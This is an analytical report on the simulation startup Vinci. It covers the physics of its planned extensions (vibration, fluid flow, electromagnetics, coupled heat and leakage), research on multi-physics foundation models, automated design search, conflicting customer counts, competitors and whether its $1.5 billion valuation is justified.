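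XLB has also simulated a flow with about 50 billion cells, more than three times Vinci's number of unknowns, and each cell holds several numbers. It ran on eight connected machines, keeping most of the data in main memory and moving portions to the GPUs. But XLB calculates how a flow changes in small time steps, and each cell needs only its neighbours' values at each step. Final temperatures and warpage are harder to compute because every point in the package affects every other, so the solver has to satisfy all the equations together.

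In chip design, NVIDIA says its cuLitho software has cut simulations of lithography, the optical process that prints circuits onto silicon, from days to hours. NVIDIA also offers cuDSS, a library that speeds up the solvers inside EDA tools. Vinci's competitors can therefore get some of the same acceleration without writing all the GPU code themselves. As they do, automatic geometry preparation will account for more of Vinci's lead, because moving a solver to a GPU doesn't reduce the days an engineer spends cleaning up geometry.

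## Extending the software from heat to other physics

Vinci now sells simulations of heat conduction, warpage and convective flow. According to Dina, it wants to simulate entire systems next, then vibration and electromagnetics. The October 2026 announcement on Simplify lists vehicles, aircraft, satellites, memory and advanced computing as targets.

Earlier statements were more optimistic about timing. In December 2025 the software simulated only heat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vinci nabs $46M to speed up chip simulations with AI* (2025). Eclipse wrote that month that Vinci was "already extending" it to fluid flow, electromagnetics and mechanics. Vinci added mechanics in February and flow by October, but electromagnetics is still only planned. In a company profile from early 2026, Eclipse expected more than ten further kinds of physics "over the coming quarters". A later version of the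 profile kept that phrase but dropped the number. Vinci added two kinds of physics in the ten months after its debut, and at that rate ten more would take over four years. A larger staff could go faster, and some additions are much easier than others.

The target industries also vary from source to source. Kabaria named aerospace, mobility and advanced materials to Chowdhry, while Electronics For You expected Vinci to move into robotics and machinery. Ten days after the funding announcement, Gayton reported that Vinci's head of technical solutions was discussing robots and humanoids, which the announcement did not list. Vinci probably hasn't decided which industry to target after semiconductors.

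Steady heat conduction is about the easiest problem on the roadmap. Temperatures vary smoothly, the temperature rise is usually proportional to the power, and standard solvers work reliably. The other kinds of physics each lack at least one of these advantages.

### Vibration

A circuit board in a car or a satellite flexes as the vehicle shakes. If the shaking matches one of the board's natural frequencies, the movement builds up and can crack solder joints. Without damping or outside forces, a meshed structure obeys

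Mü + Ku = 0

- u is the list of movements at the mesh points, and ü is the list of accelerations.
- M describes how the mass is distributed.
- K is the stiffness matrix, which gives the forces needed to move the points.

In a natural vibration, every point moves at the same frequency, so u = φ cos(ωt), where φ is the shape of the movement and ω is 2π times the frequency. The acceleration is then −ω² times the movement, which gives

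Kφ = ω²Mφ

This is an eigenvalue problem, so the solver has to find φ and ω together. It has as many solutions as the model has degrees of freedom, but engineers usually want only the few dozen with the lowest frequencies.

For example, a 0.5-kilogram cooler might sit on a board with a stiffness of 200,000 newtons per metre. Its natural frequency is √(200,000 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 2π, or about 101 hertz. If an engine shakes it at that frequency and the damping is 2% of the amount that would stop any oscillation, the cooler moves 25 times as far as it would under a steady force of the same size. An engineer who overestimated the stiffness by 21% would calculate a natural frequency 10% too high and predict that the cooler moves less than 6 times as far.

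Vibration is probably the smallest extension for Vinci. Its warpage product already has to work with the stiffness matrix K. A standard method finds the lowest vibration frequencies by repeatedly solving Ky = Mx for y, where M is the mass matrix and x is the current estimate of the vibration shape. Each solve is the same type of calculation as warpage. The inputs are harder to get right, because the stiffness depends on screws, connectors and the housing as well as the board.

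### Flow

The Navier–Stokes equations govern moving air and liquid. For a fluid whose density stays constant, they are

ρ(∂v/∂t + v·∇v) = −∇p + μ∇²v and ∇·v = 0

Here v is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density and μ the viscosity. The second equation means that as much fluid leaves each small region as enters it. To calculate cooling, the solver adds to the heat equation a term for the heat that the fluid carries, ρc v·∇T, where c is the heat capacity per kilogram.

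The term v·∇v multiplies the velocity by its own gradient, so doubling every speed quadruples the term. This makes the equations nonlinear, so engineers can no longer add up the effects of separate causes, and the solver has to start from an estimated flow and correct it repeatedly.

Flow simulation can remove one of the larger uncertainties in a heat simulation, the rate of cooling at the surface. The worked example of oxide and silicon assumed a heat transfer coefficient (h) of 100,000 watts per square metre per kelvin, so the cooled surface added 10 K. If the true value were 70,000, the surface would add 14.3 K, and even a perfect conduction solver using the assumed value would be wrong by 4.3 K. A flow solver calculates the cooling from the pump speed and channel shape.

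Turbulence limits how accurate a simulation of fluid flow can be. Whether a flow is turbulent depends on its Reynolds number, ρvL/μ, where ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, μ its viscosity and L a typical length. Air moving at 5 metres per second through 2-millimetre gaps between cooling fins has a Reynolds number of about 1,250, taking L as twice the gap, and flows smoothly. Air moving at 30 metres per second around a 4.5-metre car has a Reynolds number of about 9 million and is turbulent. The number of mesh points needed to capture every eddy grows roughly as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4. For the car, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ points, some 300,000 times the 15 billion unknowns that Vinci advertises.

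Engineers therefore usually solve for the average flow and use a turbulence model to estimate how eddies affect it. In *NeuralFVM*, Xue, Jiao and colleagues (2026) run one such model, k-ω, on GPUs. Two turbulence models can give different answers for the same car even if the solver makes no errors in either calculation. A "solver-accurate" result is therefore less certain to match reality for a car's airflow than for conduction in a chip package. Vinci's convection product starts in semiconductors, where many of the flows are smooth.

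### Electromagnetics

Part of electromagnetics is almost free for Vinci. Steady current in a chip's power wiring obeys ∇·(σ∇V) = 0, where V is the voltage and σ the electrical conductivity. This is the heat equation with different letters. High-frequency signals are much harder. At a single frequency, Maxwell's equations reduce to

∇×(μ⁻¹∇×E) − ω²εE = −iωJ

- E is the electric field and J the current that drives it.
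- μ is now the magnetic permeability, and ε is the permittivity, which describes how the material responds to an electric field.
- ∇× is the curl, a measure of how a field circulates around a point.
- i is the square root of −1, which keeps track of the timing of the waves.

The solutions are waves. A 50-gigahertz signal in a typical package insulator has a wavelength of about 3.2 millimetres, so about 31 wavelengths fit across a 100-millimetre package.

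The minus sign in front of ω² makes many standard solvers fail, as an example with two unknowns shows. The equations 2x₁ − x₂ = b₁ and −x₁ + 2x₂ = b₂ have the same form as a small heat problem. A simple solver adds half the residual to its current answer in each round, which halves the error every time. If the wave term subtracts 2 from the coefficient of x₁ in the first equation and of x₂ in the second, the equations become −x₂ = b₁ and −x₁ = b₂. These are easy to solve by hand, but if the solver starts with the same error in both unknowns, that error grows by half in every round. Subtracting half the residual instead shrinks that error but makes an error with opposite signs in the two unknowns grow.

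The conjugate gradient method can fail for a related reason, and ordinary multigrid works poorly because its coarse meshes cannot represent short waves. Other methods generally need more memory or more steps. The meshes are also large. A car's 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, so meshing one cubic metre around the bumper at ten elements per wavelength takes 17 billion elements.

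### When one kind of physics changes another

The heat examples so far assumed a fixed power, but a real chip leaks more current as it warms, which heats it further. Suppose a processor uses 800 watts for its calculations and loses

L(T) = 100 × 2^((T − 60)/25) watts

to leakage, so that leakage is 100 watts at 60 °C and doubles every 25 K. With coolant at 30 °C, the chip's temperature is T = 30 + R(800 + L(T)), where R is the temperature rise per watt. An engineer can assume 60 °C, calculate the leakage, find the new temperature and repeat:

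| Round | R = 0.04 K/W | R = 0.06 K/W | R = 0.08 K/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0 °C | 84.0 °C | 102.0 °C |
| 2 | 66.7 °C | 89.7 °C | 119.6 °C |
| 3 | 66.8 °C | 91.7 °C | 135.8 °C |
| 4 | 66.8 °C | 92.4 °C | 159.4 °C |
| Final | 66.8 °C | 93.0 °C | None |

The outcome depends on the gain, which is R times the extra leakage per kelvin. Near the final temperature, each round's change is the previous change multiplied by the gain. The gain is 0.13 with the best cooling and 0.42 with the middle one, so the temperature settles in both cases. With the worst cooling, the gain passes 1 at about 114 °C, before the temperature has settled, and the temperature runs away, although a real processor would slow down or shut off first. For this chip, runaway starts when R exceeds about 0.068 K/W.

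With the middle level of cooling, an engineer who never updated the leakage would predict 84 °C. That is 9 K too low, an error larger than the 5 K allowance in the earlier sign-off example. Getting within 0.1 K takes six rounds of simulation, or three hours at 30 minutes each, so a fast solver is even more useful here.

Many physical effects influence each other mostly in one direction. Temperature determines how a package bends, but bending barely changes the temperature unless a joint opens, so Vinci can calculate heat first and warpage second. *Vinci4D's physics model transforms chip design* (Hof, 2026) quotes Karthik Aravamudhan, a client director at Vinci, as saying that customers solve one kind of physics at a time and that Vinci tries to solve several at once. This could mean solving one combined set of equations, or exchanging results between separate solvers, as in the table. Separate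 solvers are easier to build, but exchanging results becomes slow as the gain approaches 1.

### The case for one model

Vinci argues that it can expand partly because physical laws are the same in every industry. Copper, for example, conducts heat the same way in a car as in a server. Vinci's sponsored post on Semiconductor Engineering describes a model that learns general representations of physical behaviour, potentially including fluids and electromagnetics, and applies them to new systems. Kabaria told Chowdhry that Vinci's software can be applied to any matter "you can touch".

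A more practical reason is that every kind of simulation goes through the same main steps, from reading the design to solving the equations, so Vinci can reuse much of its geometry code and some of its GPU code. Kabaria has worked on meshing and with Ford, which should help with vehicles. But chip layouts consist of flat shapes in layers, while a car has curved panels, welds and moving parts. A flow simulation also needs a mesh of the empty space around an object, with very thin elements next to its surface.

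Training data is another obstacle. According to NVIDIA, the cost of producing training simulations often limits AI models of fluid flow. Mistral AI's *Physics AI research* describes a dataset of about 30,000 simulations that covers only aircraft wings near the speed of sound. If each simulation took 10 GPU-hours at $3 an hour, the dataset would cost $900,000, which Vinci could easily afford. At 1,000 GPU-hours each, it would cost $90 million, more than a third of the round.

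Vinci generates its own training data, so for each new kind of physics it needs a good conventional solver before it can train the model. It could sell that solver until the model is ready.

Each industry also has to validate the results for itself, because matching a chipmaker's heat measurements is very little evidence that the software can predict flutter in an aircraft wing. A chipmaker can use test chips with temperature sensors, a satellite builder shakes hardware on vibration tables, and an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator.

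### Does training on several kinds of physics help?

The argument for using one model across different kinds of physics is that they share mathematical structures. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) gives the examples of diffusion (spreading out) and advection (being carried along by a flow). A model that has learned these from one set of problems should need fewer training examples to learn the next.

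Some results support this. The model in de Carvalho and Malossi's *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025) had a 46% lower mean error than earlier learned models across 12 datasets, including fluids, radiation and elastic materials. Those earlier models had different designs, so the varied training may not explain the improvement. *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing the same network with and without pre-training on simple equations. Pre-training cut the error by 10 to 25% on three harder problems, including crash simulations. With only 16 to 64 training examples, it cut a related measure of error by 28 to 30%.

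Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, found much less benefit. They tested five model designs, including GPhyT and Poseidon, on eight kinds of dynamics. Pre-training made predictions worse in 15 of the 40 combinations and raised the error by 2.3% on average. It tripled Poseidon's error on an equation for spreading reactions, which was the easiest of the eight for most of the models. Without that result, pre-training would have reduced the error by about 2.7% on average. The overall effect is close to zero, but some combinations had large gains or losses, which would be hard to predict for a new kind of physics. Waves were among the hardest cases for several models, which is a bad sign for electromagnetics.

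Pre-training on related equations can even make a network less accurate. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, Farazpay and Bora (2026) pre-trained a network on other equations and then gave it 16 examples of the target equation. Its error was 0.186, against 0.094 for a network that saw only the 16 examples. Farazpay and Bora do not extend the conclusion to large foundation models, because the problems were one-dimensional and the pre-training covered few equations.

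One explanation is that different kinds of physics pull the network's weights in different directions during training. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, built a network with a shared part, two specialised parts and a router that chooses between them. In the final test, the router sent all the data on open-channel flow to one specialist and all the data on flow through porous material to the other, and both reached low errors. Sharma and Sharma report no comparison with an ordinary network, so the specialists may not have been necessary. If specialists are necessary, Vinci's "single model" might end up as several models in one package, which would make little difference to a customer.

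Pre-training seems most useful when data is scarce. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) took two models pre-trained mostly on fluids and tested them on shock waves and fracture. Pre-training could help when there were few examples, but the advantage shrank as more became available. This is still encouraging for Vinci, which will have the least data when it enters a new field.

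Farazpay and Bora also tested adding the equation's residual to the training score, which Vinci may also do. In their largest networks, this cut the error by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5 for three nonlinear equations but gave no reliable benefit for heat. On grids too coarse to capture the detail, adding the residual made predictions for two of the nonlinear equations up to six times worse, because a coarse average of the true solution does not satisfy the original equation. Turbulence simulations nearly always use grids that are too coarse in this way.

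Most of these studies predict how something changes over time, whereas Vinci's model gives steady-state solutions. If a solver corrects every answer, as seems likely, Vinci could enter a new area of physics with a mediocre model and lose only some of its speed advantage.

### From predicting behaviour to proposing changes

Vinci also plans software that proposes design changes. Eclipse wrote in a profile in early 2026 that the software would ultimately modify design files directly. A later version of the profile, on Eclipse's site, uses the more cautious phrase "more autonomous design optimization".

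Fast simulation helps because automated search tries many designs. Hof reported that Aravamudhan told theCUBE that AI agents will increase the number of simulations companies need. But speed alone is not enough, because ten design choices with five options each give 9.8 million combinations. One machine would take 557 years to try them all at 30 minutes each, and 16 months even at 20,000 a day, the rate in Vinci's best published example.

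A better method calculates which changes would help. An engineer with 1,000 adjustable settings could change them one at a time, which takes 1,001 simulations, or about three weeks at 30 minutes each. The adjoint method needs only two. For a heat problem Ax = b, the program solves Aᵀλ = c, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped and c picks out the temperature the engineer wants to lower. If changing a setting p affects only A, the temperature changes at the rate

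−λᵀ(∂A/∂p)x

and the same λ works for every setting. In the stack of oxide and silicon, this shows that 10% better conduction would lower the bottom temperature by about 0.7 K in the oxide, 0.6 K in the silicon and 1.0 K at the cooled surface. The engineer should improve the cooling first, if the three changes cost the same.

The solver must be able to calculate these derivatives. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *DiFVM* that existing flow solvers with this ability work only on regular grids, and they present one that runs on GPUs and handles irregular meshes. Some choices, such as how many chips to stack, have no derivative, so the software has to try each option separately. Vinci's speed would help most with these choices.

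Accuracy also matters more in an automated search, because the search tends to select designs that look better in simulation than they are. Suppose 10,000 designs are equally hot and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 1 K. The design that appears coolest will typically look almost 4 K cooler than it is. A solver that corrects each answer would reduce this problem, except where the error comes from physics the solver leaves out.

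The search can also find a design that reduces heat but causes other problems. For example, moving two chips apart cools both, but it lengthens the wires between them, which slows signals and uses more power. Software that simulates only heat and warpage would still recommend the move. Vinci's software needs at least some of the electromagnetic simulation still on its roadmap to weigh that trade-off. Until then, it can suggest thermal and mechanical improvements for an engineer to check with other tools.

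## Customers, competitors and the price investors paid

Vinci will need more customers to fund these plans. It has not published its revenue or a list of customers. Since December 2025 it has given several counts of the companies that use or have tested its software, and these counts seem to conflict.

### How many customers Vinci has

| Date | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "already deployed" at "three leading semiconductor manufacturers" | Vinci |
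| December 2025 | "independently benchmarked" by "more than ten semiconductor companies" | Vinci |
| December 2025 | "Validated by over half of the world's top 20 semiconductor companies" | Vinci |
| April 2026 | "deployed at more than a dozen semiconductor and electronics organizations" | Kabaria, to Nenni |
| 2026 | "Around 14 semiconductor companies" as customers | Electronics For You |
| June 2026 | "in production with paying customers" | Kabaria, to Chowdhry |
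| October 2026 | two pilot deployments, with a target of 20 | Kabaria, to Reuters, as Dina reported |

The counts refer to different stages of a sale:

- In a benchmark, the customer compares the software's results with results it already trusts.
- In a pilot deployment, a team tries the software on current work for a limited time.
- In production use, engineers rely on it for products that the company intends to make.
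- A paid contract can start at any stage. A pilot may be free, and an early customer may get production use cheaply in return for advice.

Most of the counts are consistent. In December, Vinci said the benchmarks were in addition to the three deployments. "More than ten" means at least 11, and adding three gives 14, which matches both the number Electronics For You later gave and "more than a dozen". Over half of the top 20 is also at least 11, so these are probably the companies that ran the benchmarks. If so, Vinci was dealing with roughly the same group of companies in mid-2026 as in December 2025.

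The description changed from "benchmarked" to "deployed". Some companies may have moved from testing to regular use in those four months. But "deployed" could also cover a test, because a chipmaker has to install the software behind its own firewall before trying it on secret designs. The profile in Electronics For You doesn't make clear which is true. It lists Vinci's funding as undisclosed, although Vinci had announced $46 million in December, and it says the 14 companies use the software for stress analysis, the newer of the two products it describes.

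Kabaria was probably counting as pilots only trials bigger than a benchmark, such as one across a whole department, and only two companies had got that far. If the two pilots were just the newest ones, with a dozen older customers already in production, Kabaria would have had a much better number to give Reuters. "Paying customers" is plural, so at least two companies were paying for something by June. A reasonable guess is that about 14 companies have tested or used the software, a few of them pay for it, and two or three use it heavily.

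Kabaria told Chowdhry that Vinci competes mostly with "decades of muscle memory" about how simulation works, rather than with other suppliers. So besides running benchmarks, Vinci's staff meet with customers to map how they work now. That takes a lot of time for a company of 70 people that wants 18 more pilots. The work should be lighter after the sale, because Vinci says its warpage product needs no "forward-deployed engineering", meaning supplier engineers working at the customer's site.

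### AMD as investor, endorser, supplier and possible user

AMD is the only chipmaker that has publicly backed Vinci, though its stake is probably small. SiliconANGLE's *physical AI investments power AMD ecosystem growth* (2026) reports that AMD Ventures invests between $1 million and tens of millions of dollars in a company. If Vinci's $1.5 billion valuation includes the new money, $25 million would have bought about 1.7% of the company.

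AMD Ventures also takes observer seats, which let it attend board meetings but not vote, in about half the companies it invests in. AMD has not said whether it has one at Vinci. Other chipmakers would have reason to ask, because AMD competes with many of them and boards discuss customers. Their design files would stay behind their own firewalls either way.

Brian Amick, the senior vice president who commented on the round for AMD, is a well-qualified judge. AMD's *More About Brian* lists central design methodology among his responsibilities, along with signal and power integrity, so he oversees people who help decide how AMD's engineers design chips. However, AMD Ventures provides publicity to the companies it invests in, including jointly written blog posts, benchmark features and speaking slots at AMD events, so any of them could expect a friendly quotation.

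Amick praised fast simulation and said AMD was excited to support Vinci as it brings the software to engineering teams. This doesn't mean that AMD's own engineers use the software, so Simplify overstates the quotation when it says that Amick "endorsed production use".

AMD also supplies hardware for Vinci's software. AMD Ventures helps the companies it invests in buy GPUs or get them through cloud providers, and tune their software for the chips. Since Vinci plans to spend part of the round on computing power, some of AMD's investment may come back to AMD as sales.

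The evidence that AMD uses Vinci's software is indirect. The two-chip package that Vinci simulated for "one of the largest semiconductor companies" used SoIC, a chip-stacking technology from the manufacturer TSMC. AMD uses SoIC in several processors, including the MI300X, so it could be the unnamed company, but so could TSMC or another TSMC customer. AMD has probably at least tested the software, but nothing published shows that AMD pays for it.

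### The main competitors

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens already sell heat simulation to chip designers. Nvidia mostly provides parts that other companies use to build simulation products. PhysicsX is the best-funded start-up in the field.

| Company | Products closest to Vinci's | How they work | Hold on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Celsius Studio | Finite elements for solids and flow simulation for cooling; AI searches for better designs | Works with Cadence's own layout tools for chips, packages and boards |
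| Synopsys | Ansys RedHawk-SC Electrothermal, Icepak and Mechanical; SimAI | Conventional solvers; SimAI is a surrogate | Many chipmakers already use Ansys tools for sign-off |
| Siemens | Calibre 3DThermal and 3DStress; Altair PhysicsAI | Conventional solvers linked to the chip layout; PhysicsAI is a surrogate | Most makers of advanced chips check their layouts with Calibre |
| Nvidia | PhysicsNeMo; Apollo | Open software and pre-trained models for building simulation products | Much GPU simulation software depends on its chips and programming tools |
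| PhysicsX | A platform for engineering models | Surrogates and larger pre-trained models | Models that customers have built from their own simulations |

Siemens's Calibre products work most like Vinci's, because they also build their models from the layout of the stacked chips. An engineer who already checks layouts in Calibre can check heat and stress in related software. Vinci's advantage has to come from handling more detail, running faster, or covering the board and package as well as the chips.

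Simulation fast enough to keep up with the engineer has also existed for years. In 2017, Ansys introduced Discovery Live, which uses a GPU to update results while the engineer edits a shape, and PTC later built the technology into its own design software. These tools give quick estimates, mostly for mechanical parts, and engineers usually confirm the final design with a slower solver. Their resolution is far too coarse for fine chip wiring. If Continuous Physics Reasoning becomes as immediate as Kabaria hopes, its novelty will be giving immediate results at sign-off accuracy on a full package.

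The three EDA companies have also been buying simulation businesses outside chip design. Synopsys bought Ansys for about $35 billion in July 2025, and Siemens bought Altair for about $10 billion that March. In September 2025, Cadence agreed to buy the simulation business of the Swedish company Hexagon for €2.7 billion. If Vinci expands into vehicles and aircraft, it will compete with the same three companies, which already have customers there and test results going back decades.

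Nvidia has invested in several of Vinci's competitors. It bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares in December 2025 and backs PhysicsX. In April 2025, it invested in Rescale, whose software helps engineers run simulations of products such as race cars. Reuters' *Engineering software startup Rescale raises $115 million from Applied Materials, Nvidia* named the venture arm of Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, as another investor. Nvidia gains from these companies' success, much as AMD gains from Vinci's.

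Nvidia may threaten Vinci more through its free models than through its investments. PhysicsNeMo, the successor to the 2021 physics-informed software SimNet, lets a company train simulation models without writing the basic code. In November 2025, Nvidia announced Apollo, a family of open pre-trained models, and named Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys and PhysicsX among the companies that would use them. A rival could start from one of these models instead of training its own on terabytes of data, but it would still need good meshing and a solver to correct the answers.

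Most other start-ups have far less money. BeyondMath, a London company with its own pre-trained physics model, raised $18.5 million in its seed round, and Vinci's Series B was more than 13 times as large. Quanscient (2026), a Finnish company that runs simulations of several kinds of physics in the cloud, raised €10 million in May 2026.

### Bundling and older software

Simplify lists bundling as a risk to Vinci. Ansys, Siemens and Cadence can sell simulation with software that customers already depend on. If a chipmaker paid one of them $40 million a year for design tools, the supplier could add heat and warpage simulation at renewal for another 2%, or $800,000 a year. The software already exists and costs little to copy, so nearly all of that would be profit. Vinci would have to persuade the customer to sign a separate contract, pay for a security review and perhaps buy new GPUs.

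Manufacturers such as TSMC also test and certify simulation tools for their own processes. A chip designer who uses a certified tool for sign-off can more easily defend that choice if something goes wrong. Established suppliers have worked with the manufacturers for many years.

Vinci has so far avoided competing directly with the EDA companies. According to Electronics For You, its software adds to existing EDA tools rather than replacing them. That makes it easier to try, but customers have to pay for it on top of their existing tools. The EDA companies can't easily lock Vinci out, because its software reads GDSII and OASIS files, which customers already use to send designs to manufacturers.

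The argument for Vinci is that its larger competitors have old software and old habits. Kabaria told Nenni that these companies designed their products for specialists who run simulations occasionally. Many of the products contain code from several acquired companies, and customers expect an old model to give the same answer after an update, so rewriting the software is slow and risky. Vinci could design for GPUs and automatic meshing from the beginning.

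Pricing may hold the three EDA companies back more than code. Simulation companies often charge by the number of users and the number of processor cores a simulation runs on. If a supplier made its solver 1,000 times faster and let any engineer use it, a customer could do the same work with far fewer licences, and the supplier could lose income that a start-up doesn't have to protect. But competition can force a supplier to accept that loss, and all three companies are already moving solvers to GPUs.

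Bundling probably threatens Vinci most in routine work. If a package is simple enough to simulate with averaged wiring, an engineer has little reason to pay extra for full detail. Cheap tools that can't handle the largest AI packages don't compete with Vinci for that work, so it should be able to charge high prices there for as long as its lead in detail lasts. A competitor that fell behind could also buy Vinci, since its $1.5 billion valuation is less than a twentieth of what Synopsys paid for Ansys.

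### What investors paid for similar companies

PhysicsX is the closest comparison. Dina (2026), in *PhysicsX raises $300M at $2.4bn for AI physics simulation*, reported that the company's valuation had doubled in a year to $2.4 billion. The law firm Bird & Bird, which advised an investor in PhysicsX's $135 million round in 2025, put its total funding after that round at nearly $170 million. The $300 million raised in June 2026 brings the total to about $470 million, so PhysicsX is valued at about 5.1 times the money it has raised. Vinci's $1.5 billion valuation is also about 5.1 times the $296 million it has raised.

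Vinci had a higher valuation per employee than PhysicsX. Its valuation works out at about $21 million for each of its 70 people. PhysicsX had more than 150 people in 2025, so its valuation is at most $16 million per person unless its staff has shrunk since then. Bird & Bird also reported that PhysicsX's revenue had more than quadrupled since November 2023, but gave no amount.

The PhysicsX deal only weakly supports Vinci's price, because Temasek led both rounds. Temasek had also invested in PhysicsX in 2025, so in June it put a higher price on a company it already partly owned. It may well have used one deal as a guide for the other. Owning shares in both companies also protects Temasek if only one approach succeeds.

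Acquisitions of older engineering software companies are more useful comparisons, because their revenue is public. Dina reported that Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, agreed to buy PTC for $22.6 billion in the same week as Vinci's round. PTC makes software for designing products and keeping track of design files.

| Company bought | Buyer | Price | Annual revenue before the deal | Price ÷ revenue |
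|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTC | Schneider Electric | $22.6 billion | $2.7 billion | about 8 |
| Ansys | Synopsys | $35 billion | $2.3 billion | about 15 |
| Altair | Siemens | $10 billion | $0.6 billion | about 16 |

The two simulation companies sold for about twice PTC's revenue multiple. Buyers of a whole company usually pay extra for control, which Vinci's investors did not get. A young company can still be worth a higher multiple than any of these three, because its revenue may grow much faster.

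### What revenue would support $1.5 billion

Since Vinci's revenue isn't public, the calculation has to run backwards, from the price to the revenue that would justify it at different multiples:

| Valuation ÷ revenue | Annual revenue | Per customer, with 14 customers | Per customer, with 20 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 million | $10.7 million | $7.5 million |
| 20 | $75 million | $5.4 million | $3.75 million |
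| 50 | $30 million | $2.1 million | $1.5 million |

These are large amounts for simulation software. Before Synopsys bought it, Ansys had revenue of about $2.5 billion from roughly 50,000 customers, an average of $50,000 each. Many of those customers were small firms, and a large chipmaker pays far more than the average. But even the lowest amount in the table is 30 times that average, and Vinci's software covers only a few kinds of physics.

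Kabaria told Chowdhry that Vinci's market includes computing and specialist labour as well as software, and the prices look less extreme when compared with spending on all three. If a simulation specialist costs a company $250,000 a year, $1.5 million would pay for six and $7.5 million for 30. A big chipmaker might accept the lower price if the software let ordinary engineers run their own simulations, but the higher price would be hard to justify by savings on labour alone.

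Getting a chip to market sooner is worth much more. An AI chip with sales of $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so if better simulation saved one day, the added sales could pay for even the most expensive contract in the table. But heat is only one of many things that can delay a chip, and a customer won't pay Vinci the full value of a saved day if a competitor can save the same day for less.

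Vinci has to win sales one organisation at a time, which seems to limit it more than the size of the total market does. Kabaria told Nenni that about a million specialists worldwide know how to run complex simulations, so revenue of $150 million a year would be only $150 for each of them.

Vinci's current revenue is probably well below $30 million, because few companies seem to be beyond testing. If five customers paid $1 million each, the valuation would be 300 times revenue. For investors to triple their money in five years, Vinci would have to be worth $4.5 billion, even if it issued no more shares. At 15 times revenue, about what Synopsys paid for Ansys, that would require $300 million in annual revenue. Starting from $5 million, revenue would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year for five years.

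At $1.5 million per customer, Vinci would need 200 customers to bring in $300 million a year. There aren't that many large chipmakers, so it would have to sell each one several products at much higher prices or find most of its customers in other industries.
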